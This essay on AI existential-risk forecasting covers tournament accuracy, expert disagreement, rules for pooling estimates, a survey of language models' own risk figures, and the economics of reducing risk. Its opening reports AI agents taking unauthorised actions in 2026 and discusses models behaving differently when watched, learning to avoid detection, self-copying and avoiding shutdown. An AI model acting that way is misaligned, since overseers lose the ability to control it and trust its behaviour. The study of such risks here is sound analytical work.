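In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took actions that nobody had authorised. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view think these incidents are the failure the two predicted, in which capable systems pursue a task by means their makers never intended. People closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view think they were ordinary security lapses, which staff caught and companies can fix with tighter controls.

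Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this kind of split. They suggested that, when asked to imagine a system resisting shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI will picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic will picture something that barely meets the definition. A sceptic they called James said in 2023 that even a positive finding from METR might not worry him, because the abilities might be weak and might not harm anyone, and people would respond with better safeguards. One member of the concerned group said that such a finding would make her slightly *less* worried, because it would show that the tests worked.

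The incidents fit both views, since both sides expect agents to misbehave sometimes and people to catch some of them. The two sides disagree about what will happen as the systems improve. If these are ordinary lapses that ordinary repairs can fix, each new generation of models should attempt fewer unauthorised actions when given the same tasks and access, and a repair made in one setting should hold in others. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the attempts should continue in new forms, and training against them should partly teach models to avoid getting caught.

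To tell these apart, investigators would have to compare how a model behaves when it has reason to think people are watching with how it behaves when it seems to be alone, in tests it can't distinguish from real work. A fall in reported incidents wouldn't be enough, because better behaviour and better concealment would both produce one. If more capable models behaved equally well in both conditions, the concerned side should worry less. If the difference grew with each generation despite repeated attempts to fix it, it would be hard to keep calling the incidents ordinary lapses.

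## Whose forecasts have proved more accurate?

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked. So far, the people who predicted the past few years most accurately haven't tended to give higher or lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe than other forecasters. If they had, that would be a reason to move toward their estimates.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. Those 38 questions covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the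 public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

On AI, both groups expected less progress than happened, and the superforecasters missed by more.

| AI result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
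| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each of the first four rows and multiplying the ratios gives about 65. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to misjudge all four. Together they may be little stronger evidence than a single outcome, which would favour the experts by a factor of between two and four.

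Expecting faster change made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions but less accurate on two questions about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

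Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules.

The institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test, however, because it measured accuracy on 38 questions, only a few of them about AI.

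### More underestimates

Experts haven't always predicted AI progress more accurately than other forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The forecasters underestimated progress in the first contest, which began in 2021, and again in the one for 2023. Experts underestimated it even more.

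LEAP's panel made a similar mistake at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

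A model reached the five-year forecast within weeks, but a reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so the panel was off by three problems, though still in the same direction as the XPT's participants.

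### People who expected rapid progress

Forecasters who worry about AI have not simply exaggerated its progress. About the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted how far AI would get that year. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The research organisation Epoch AI checked their answers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

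| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

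These forecasters were fairly close on most of the tests, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI didn't compare the most worried respondents with the least worried, so we can't tell from its results which group predicted better.

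Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith's scenario a 65% chance, has an unusually long public forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) rates seven of his nine predictions for 2022 as completely correct, along with five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. That is impressive for detailed predictions written before ChatGPT existed, but his accuracy fell for later years.

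In 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes far more capable than people within a year. Lifland told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, so they were a serious forecast by at least one person, though nobody expected every detail to come true.

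The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). On quantitative measures, it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, although it had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and found a lead of at most two months.

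The 65% is a rough figure. It is an average across categories, while the average across the 15 individual predictions is 75%. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Its lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can observe directly. One of the scenario's authors said in a comment on the site Second Thoughts that this grade was low mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was at the start of 2025. People grading their own work also have a reason to be generous, especially where a prediction used vague words such as "frequently".

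Later evidence raised the grade. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, puts reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His group had expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but some people were much further off. Two failed predictions listed in *2025 in AI predictions* were a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year and an offer to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of the year.

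### What an early date means

Forecasts of AI progress are easy to misread when people disagree about what a milestone would show. One such milestone is AI beating the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute compares their predictions with those of AI systems. In LEAP results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

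Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many who gave early dates had added that an AI win wouldn't mean much. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems now answer. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps a great deal. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. The institute had included such doubts in its full report but not in the blog post.

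Good Judgment has a commercial interest in showing that its forecasters are hard to replace, but its complaint was reasonable. A person who thinks a test is easy can expect AI to pass it early without expecting AI to transform anything soon.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The panel's forecasts haven't resolved, because they require AI to outperform superforecasters. All three medians look too late, though the superforecasters' was the closest. A straight line through earlier scores did better, with the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* using one in October 2025 to project parity in late 2026.

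Even parity may be less impressive than it seems, because on some of the questions forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the prices they were given. Someone who copied the price would have scored better than most of them.

### From progress to catastrophe

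Checking someone's forecasts of AI progress tests only part of their forecast of catastrophe. Suppose Ann gives a 30% chance that AI will outdo people at everything by 2100, and a 1% chance that such AI, if built, would cause a catastrophe by then. Ben gives 90% and 10%. If neither sees any other route to disaster, Ann's overall risk is 0.3% and Ben's is 9%, which is 30 times as high. After a run of surprising AI results, Ann accepts Ben's 90%. Her overall risk triples to 0.9%, but Ben's is still ten times as high because the results didn't show whether people could keep such systems under control.

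Ann might also raise her 1%, since faster progress leaves people less time to prepare. Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress in the XPT therefore have some reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe. How much they should raise them depends on how much of their optimism came from expecting slow progress.

Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over, even from one kind of AI question to another. The forecasters in Epoch AI's study predicted AI's scores well on tests with a clear trend, but did worse on its effects in the world. Of the ranges they were 80% sure of, 87% included the result for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% included the companies' revenue. OpenAI also raised from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster had given this only a 30% chance.

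A good record on rare events can also mislead. A rule that always predicts no change did as well as the XPT's individual forecasters. That rule would give human extinction a probability of zero, and its record on extinction would stay perfect unless extinction happened.

### What a quiet decade would show

Perhaps time alone will settle the argument, if the years pass and nothing terrible happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%. Both think the yearly risk is the same throughout the 74 years from 2026. Their chances of getting through the next ten years without a catastrophe are then:

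- First forecaster: 0.99^(10/74) = 99.86%
- Second forecaster: 0.90^(10/74) = 98.59%

A quiet decade would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 99.86/98.59, or 1.013. An observer who first thought each equally likely to be right would then give the first forecaster a 50.3% chance of being right. Even if every year until 2100 were quiet, the factor would be 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

The result changes if the second forecaster expects the danger to come early. If she put half of her 10% in the next decade, a quiet decade would favour the first forecaster by a factor of about 1.05. A quiet decade is stronger evidence against someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. If the yearly risk is constant, a forecast of 90% by 2100 implies a 73% chance of a quiet decade, so the factor would be 1.36.

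### Questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters need questions that resolve within a few years and that worried and unworried people answer differently. Researchers have already asked several, including the three below. One, from the XPT, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The other two come from the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The last two columns show how strongly each answer would favour the group that thought it more likely.

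| Event by 2030 | Less worried group | More worried group | If it happens, favours the more worried by | If not, favours the less worried by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 9% | 9 | 1.09 |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 25 | 1.32 |
| AI writes better AI software and deploys it without permission | 2% | 10% | 5 | 1.09 |

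Even a "no" on any of these questions would distinguish the groups more than a decade without a catastrophe would distinguish forecasters who put the risk at 1% from those who put it at 10%. But the factors measure only which group predicted these events better, and the participants expected even the answer to the METR question to do little to resolve their disagreement about catastrophe.

LEAP adds questions with earlier deadlines, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, an institute staff member defended the value of questions that could change people's minds and promised some about risk. The panel answered those in 2026. The AI Futures Project is tracking AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up AI research.

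*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes new tournaments that would keep scoring people on short-term accuracy while trying new ways to advance long-term debates. Most of the early questions so far measure how fast AI is improving. To test the other parts of a catastrophe forecast, a tournament would need many more questions about whether safeguards hold, how much harm failures cause and how quickly governments respond.

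## How should conflicting estimates be combined?

Track records haven't shown whose estimate of catastrophe to believe, so readers still have to interpret widely differing estimates. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median estimate was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. In September 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania described the same difficulty with AI Impacts' latest survey, where the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for extinction or similar disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. He wrote that people can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts disagree, and asked, "What is a non-expert supposed to do with these numbers?"

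A non-expert can try to work out which experts deserve more trust, or take some kind of average of their estimates. Philosophers have also studied a simpler case, a disagreement between two people who consider each other equally competent.

### When equals disagree

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends watching a horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is just as confident that Horse B did. Before they disagreed, each considered the other an equally good judge of races. Elga argues for the equal-weight view, on which each should now think the two of them are equally likely to be right.

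He argues that any other response has absurd consequences. Suppose one friend stays 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she is the better judge, without checking any of the results.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) is also sympathetic to meeting in the middle. He argues that people should often become much less confident when competent people with roughly the same evidence disagree with them. He regards such disagreement as good news because it gives everyone a chance to correct their mistakes.

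Elga argues that, despite appearances, the equal-weight view doesn't require people to give up almost every opinion on a controversial subject. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth is clever and well informed, but Ann doesn't consider her a peer on this subject, so the equal-weight view doesn't require Ann to move halfway toward Beth's opinion.

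The dispute about AI is more like Ann and Beth's than like the horse race. A sceptic who thinks the concerned group is wrong about the pace of progress, the effects of training and the competence of governments can reasonably doubt its conclusion, and the group can doubt his for the same reason. Elga's answer explains how both sides could keep their estimates after eight weeks of argument, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer either estimate.

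Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal-weight view because it ignores how well each person read the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk, and two careless readers arrive at 60% and 70%. If they split the difference at 65%, the equal-weight view seems to make their answer reasonable, although both misread the evidence. Kelly thinks a rational response depends on all the evidence a person has, including the original evidence and other people's opinions of it. Someone who read the original evidence correctly may therefore revise their estimate less than someone who didn't.

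That seems right as an account of what makes a belief reasonable, but it is hard to use in a dispute where both sides think they are the careful readers. The equal-weight view has a problem too. As Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, many competent philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it.

### Goldman's tests

Most people have not formed their own view of the technical evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could choose between two experts and lists five sources of evidence: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

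A novice usually can't judge the arguments directly, because they depend on claims that only specialists can check. Goldman suggests watching how each expert responds to the other's objections. If one always has an answer and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Speed and fluency are a poor guide, since debaters can practise both.

The exchange between the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026 shows how little this can settle. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise to omniscience, because any system solves some problems better than others and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that the same trend will eventually carry AI past humans. A novice can see that Alexander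 replied to Pinker's objection, but she would have to know a good deal about how science works to judge whether the need for experiments would hold such a system back. In the adversarial collaboration, each side could also describe the other's best arguments, so neither had a clear advantage under Goldman's test.

Counting experts works best when almost all of them agree, and Goldman warns against letting a modest majority decide. About half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. That count shows that concern isn't a fringe opinion, but not whether 1% or 25% is nearer the truth.

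Weighing estimates by credentials requires deciding which fields count. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the assumption that the people who build AI must know its dangers best. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus that most of the worried insiders know very little about the areas where they expect disaster. In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen looked instead to people who study how destructive actions spread through a society and its economy, and did not see them protesting in large numbers.

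Michael Vermeer of RAND, who specialises in the security risks of new technologies, goes further in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls extinction estimates "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He and his colleagues had studied extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but concluded that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles.

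No single field covers the whole question. A machine-learning researcher may know whether training gives a system reliable aims, while a virologist knows more about whether a designed disease could kill everyone. Credentials can therefore help a reader decide whom to believe about one step of an argument, but they are much less useful for choosing between two overall probabilities.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with cancer research, where studies paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions about new drugs 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies paid for by drug companies. If only one of two experts has such an interest, a novice should trust the other more. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every expert may be biased, or when nobody knows which ones are, and suspects that this is the usual situation. It is certainly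 the situation in the AI debate, where companies, academics and safety researchers all have something to gain from their opinions. Their biases don't all point the same way, so a reader can't correct for them by moving every estimate in the same direction.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Alexander applies this test to Pinker, who he says seems to have doubted at every generation since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent. The test helps with the pace of AI progress, which forecasters have underestimated more often than overestimated. But it doesn't help us choose between estimates of catastrophic risk, because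 people's accuracy so far has had almost no correlation with their estimates of that risk.

Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and recommends giving up on picking the right expert. For AI risk, the five tests support taking the danger seriously and expecting fairly fast progress, but they don't show whether 20% or 0.12% is the better estimate.

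### Two averages

If a reader can't choose between the experts, she can pool their estimates, which means combining them into one by a rule. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean. For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean and median of 20% and 0.12% are both 10.06%, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint. In larger groups, the median doesn't depend on how far away the extreme answers are, so careless or dishonest ones have less effect on it, but whatever the extreme forecasters know is also lost.

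The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for his headline figure of 1.6%, works differently. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, o = p/(1 − p). The rule multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O/(1 + O)

The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for 20% and about 0.0012 for 0.12%. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which gives a pooled probability of 1.7%. The results of the two rules therefore differ by a factor of six.

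The two means differ because they are midpoints on different scales. The arithmetic mean is ten percentage points from each estimate, which makes it half the concerned group's figure but 84 times the sceptics'. The geometric mean differs from each estimate by the same factor, about 14 in odds. Changing one estimate at a time shows which forecaster affects the result most.

| Concerned estimate | Sceptical estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
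|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.06% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.0001% | 10.00% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes if the sceptic says one in a million instead of one in 800, because the high estimate dominates. The same change cuts the geometric mean by a factor of more than 30. The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to very confident estimates, whether high or low. *Aggregating forecasts* gives the example of one person who thinks the chance of rain is 80% and another who thinks it is 99%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 95.2%, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 89.5%.

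A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, since zero times anything is zero. If 999 people say 20% and one says 0%, the pooled probability is 0%. If someone else says 100%, their odds are infinite and the result is undefined. AI Impacts received both answers. An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. With nine forecasters at 20% and one at zero, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives 12.6%, while 0.0001% gives 6.7%.

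### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the forecasters is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with the example of a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If each is equally likely to be right, her probability should be half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which would lead her to turn down good bets. A reader raised the same objection to Bates's figure.

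The geometric mean suits forecasters who each have part of the relevant information. It also gives the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both sides learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each side's odds double, and so do the pooled odds. With the arithmetic mean, the same evidence gives 16.8% if they update first and 18.3% if they pool first.

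This is less of a problem than it looks. The concerned side gave the new evidence a higher probability than the sceptics did, so the reader should now trust that side a little more. If she raises its weight from 50% to 54.5%, as Bayes' rule requires, she gets 18.3% either way. The arithmetic mean goes wrong only if she keeps the weights equal after one side has predicted better.

Most of the evidence from forecasting contests favours the geometric mean of odds. *Aggregating forecasts* cites Allard and colleagues for the theory and Satopää and colleagues for the data, which cover forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. In that dataset and another from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean and the median.

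These results come mostly from questions whose answers weren't extremely unlikely, where the choice of rule makes little difference. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 44.5%. By contrast, the XPT's superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed by factors of billions. Moving a forecast from one in a trillion to one in a million multiplies its odds by about a million, and so does moving it from one in a million to 50%. Both changes therefore have the same effect on the geometric mean, even though the first would change almost nobody's behaviour.

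For catastrophe from AI, the arithmetic mean seems the better starting point, because the two sides disagree about how the technology will develop and can't both be largely right. The weights needn't be equal, though. A reader who gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right, and the sceptics 90%, should put the risk at 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% = 2.1%. The geometric mean's 1.7% corresponds to giving the concerned group a chance of about 8%, so preferring that figure requires a reason to trust the sceptics more than ten times as much.

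### Pushing the average further

Forecasters sometimes "extremise" a pooled estimate, which means moving it further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one:

O′ = O^a, with a > 1

Suppose two doctors each start by giving a patient a 50% chance of having an infection. Each runs a different test and raises the estimate to 80%, or odds of four to one. If the tests are independent, the combined odds are sixteen to one, or 94%. Averaging the two estimates gives only 80%, because each doctor's estimate leaves out the other's test. Extremising with a = 2, which squares the odds, gives the correct 94%. In practice, people's evidence overlaps, and Satopää and colleagues found that values of a between about 1.2 and 3.9 worked best.

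The method gives strange results when applied to AI risk. With a = 2, the pooled estimate falls from 1.7% to 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptics' figure. With a = 3.9, it falls to about one in seven million.

The formula treats 50% as everyone's starting point, but most people start much lower for an unprecedented disaster. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises the estimate to 5%. Together, the two pieces of evidence should raise it to about 22%, but the standard formula with a = 2 lowers it to 0.3%. Measuring from the shared starting point would fix this, but for AI nobody agrees on that point.

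### When agreement adds nothing

Extremising goes wrong in another way if the forecasters have the same evidence. In that case a second opinion may add nothing, and Goldman shows exactly when. Let H be a claim, such as "this technology is dangerous", and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Their joint testimony should multiply a listener's odds on H by

[P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X if H is false)]

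Suppose an expert warns of a real danger 80% of the time and of an imaginary one 20% of the time. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by four, which raises a listener's estimate from 50% to 80%. A warning from a second expert who is equally reliable and works independently multiplies the odds by four again, raising the estimate to 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first says, he would agree whether she was right or wrong, so his agreement adds no information and the estimate should stay at 80%. The same is true if he agrees with her 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right.

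The second expert adds evidence only if he has some chance of catching the first one's mistakes. He could run his own experiment, or he could start from her argument, look for objections she missed, and accept her conclusion only after answering them. Experts who have read the same books can therefore still add evidence, but they are more likely to share mistakes.

By a standard formula, if experts' errors are similar in size and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n experts is as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a thousand experts, or even a million, is about as reliable as the average of ten independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI risk, because measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers.

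A survey of more than a thousand researchers can therefore measure what researchers believe quite precisely without measuring the risk precisely. Elga's view has the same limit, since he accepts that 99 disagreeing peers should far outweigh a person's own opinion, provided they assessed the question independently.

### Asking 241 language models

AI systems provide an unusually clear case of agreement that may add little evidence. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the broadest extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk tested each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access, on 6 November 2026.

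| Answers to the same question | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

If the models were independent experts, their mean would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Developers train these models on much of the same human writing, including published polls, and then use similar methods to adjust what the models will say. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

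The models' estimates may reflect a rough average of many human statements, in which 10% is a common figure. They weren't simply copied from the latest survey, because at least half of the models came out by 5 March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published its 2024 median of 10%, and the 2023 median was only 5%.

Some differences between models are harder to explain as repetition. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Newer models' estimates were no higher than those of older models, but they were closer together. Longer reasoning barely changed the central estimate, though at the maximum setting it raised the top of the range by 2.7 points. Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88% of answers.

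Kauk considers whether better models have more information about their own abilities, but he can't establish this from his data. Price is only a rough measure of capability, and newer models may give similar answers because their training data overlap more. He used a single English prompt, and he notes that a model's output isn't a belief. A stronger test would be to train models without any published estimates and see whether they still answer 10%. Until someone does that, the answers from 241 models deserve little more weight than the human opinions in their training data, which a reader has probably counted already.

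### When to give a range

Pooling also requires that the estimates be of the same thing. A reader of Hanania's essay suggested that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Averaging such a forecast with one that assumes no restrictions does not give a valid estimate under either assumption.

Old forecasts are a related problem. Elga describes a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that her listener has been seeding the clouds. Even if he trusts her judgment completely, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her 5%. Likewise, someone who trusts the XPT's forecasters should use their 2022 answers only as a starting point for estimating what they would say after four more years of AI progress.

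Even a well-made average does not show how much people disagree. If everyone on a panel gives 10%, the mean is 10%. If half give 20% and half give 0.12%, the mean is still about 10%, although nobody on the panel gave that estimate. On the second panel, finding out which half is right would either raise the estimate to 20% or cut it to 0.12%.

Calculating both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds shows how much the choice of rule matters. If the two are close, a single number loses little. If they differ severalfold, as they do here, the choice affects the answer more than most new evidence would, and it is more honest to report a range. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are usually enough, along with the number of people and the exact question they were asked. This range shows what the experts think, but it isn't a margin of error, because they may all share a mistake and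 the true risk may lie outside the range.

For the adversarial collaboration, even a range would mislead without an explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants for their opposing views. Averaging the two medians gives both groups equal weight, whether or not they deserve it. Reporting the medians of 20% and 0.12% separately is clearer, and readers who need one number can state how much they trust each group.

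## Does it matter for decisions whether the risk is 0.1%, 1% or 10%?

People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 can sometimes agree about what to do. But the size of the risk matters when deciding how much to spend on safety, how long to wait, or whether to build advanced AI at all. Simple models of these decisions show where the best choice changes, and that choice often depends as much on how people value money and longer lives as on the risk itself.

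### Why the mean matters

To find the expected value of a choice, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add the products. A ticket with a 2% chance of paying $1,000 has an expected value of $20, so someone who buys thousands of them for $15 each will almost certainly make money.

Suppose the buyer doesn't know the chance of winning. Her ticket is equally likely to have come from any of ten machines. Nine of them sell tickets that win 0.1% of the time, and one sells tickets that win 20% of the time. For a choice she has to make now, she should use the mean chance of winning, which is 2.09% and makes the ticket worth $20.90. The median chance is 0.1%, which would value the ticket at only $1.

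The reader who trusts the sceptics nine times as much as the concerned group is in the same position. She thinks the risk is probably 0.12%, but she should act on her pooled figure of 2.1%.

### The price of a risk

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not what anyone would sell their life for. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

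The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

| Risk removed | Worth per person | In years of US output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.12 |
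| 0.12% (the median sceptic) | $12,000 | 0.14 |
| 1% | $100,000 | 1.2 |
| 10% | $1 million | 12 |
| 20% (the median concerned participant) | $2 million | 24 |

The same reader should value removing the whole risk at 0.9 × $12,000 + 0.1 × $2 million, or about $211,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the sceptics are wrong.

The larger sums aren't realistic prices. Agencies derive the $10 million figure from how people treat small risks, and a typical American, who consumes about $56,000 a year, couldn't pay $2 million. Because the payment protects decades of life, people could spread it over time. Jones suggests that paying 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate for a 1% risk that arrives within 10 to 20 years.

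Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that a rich country will accept large losses to avoid a risk of that size, though Jones acknowledges that 4% may not have been the right amount.

### How much risk the money removes

People who quote the $100,000 often leave out that it is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. Spending that leaves the risk unchanged is worth nothing, however high the risk is.

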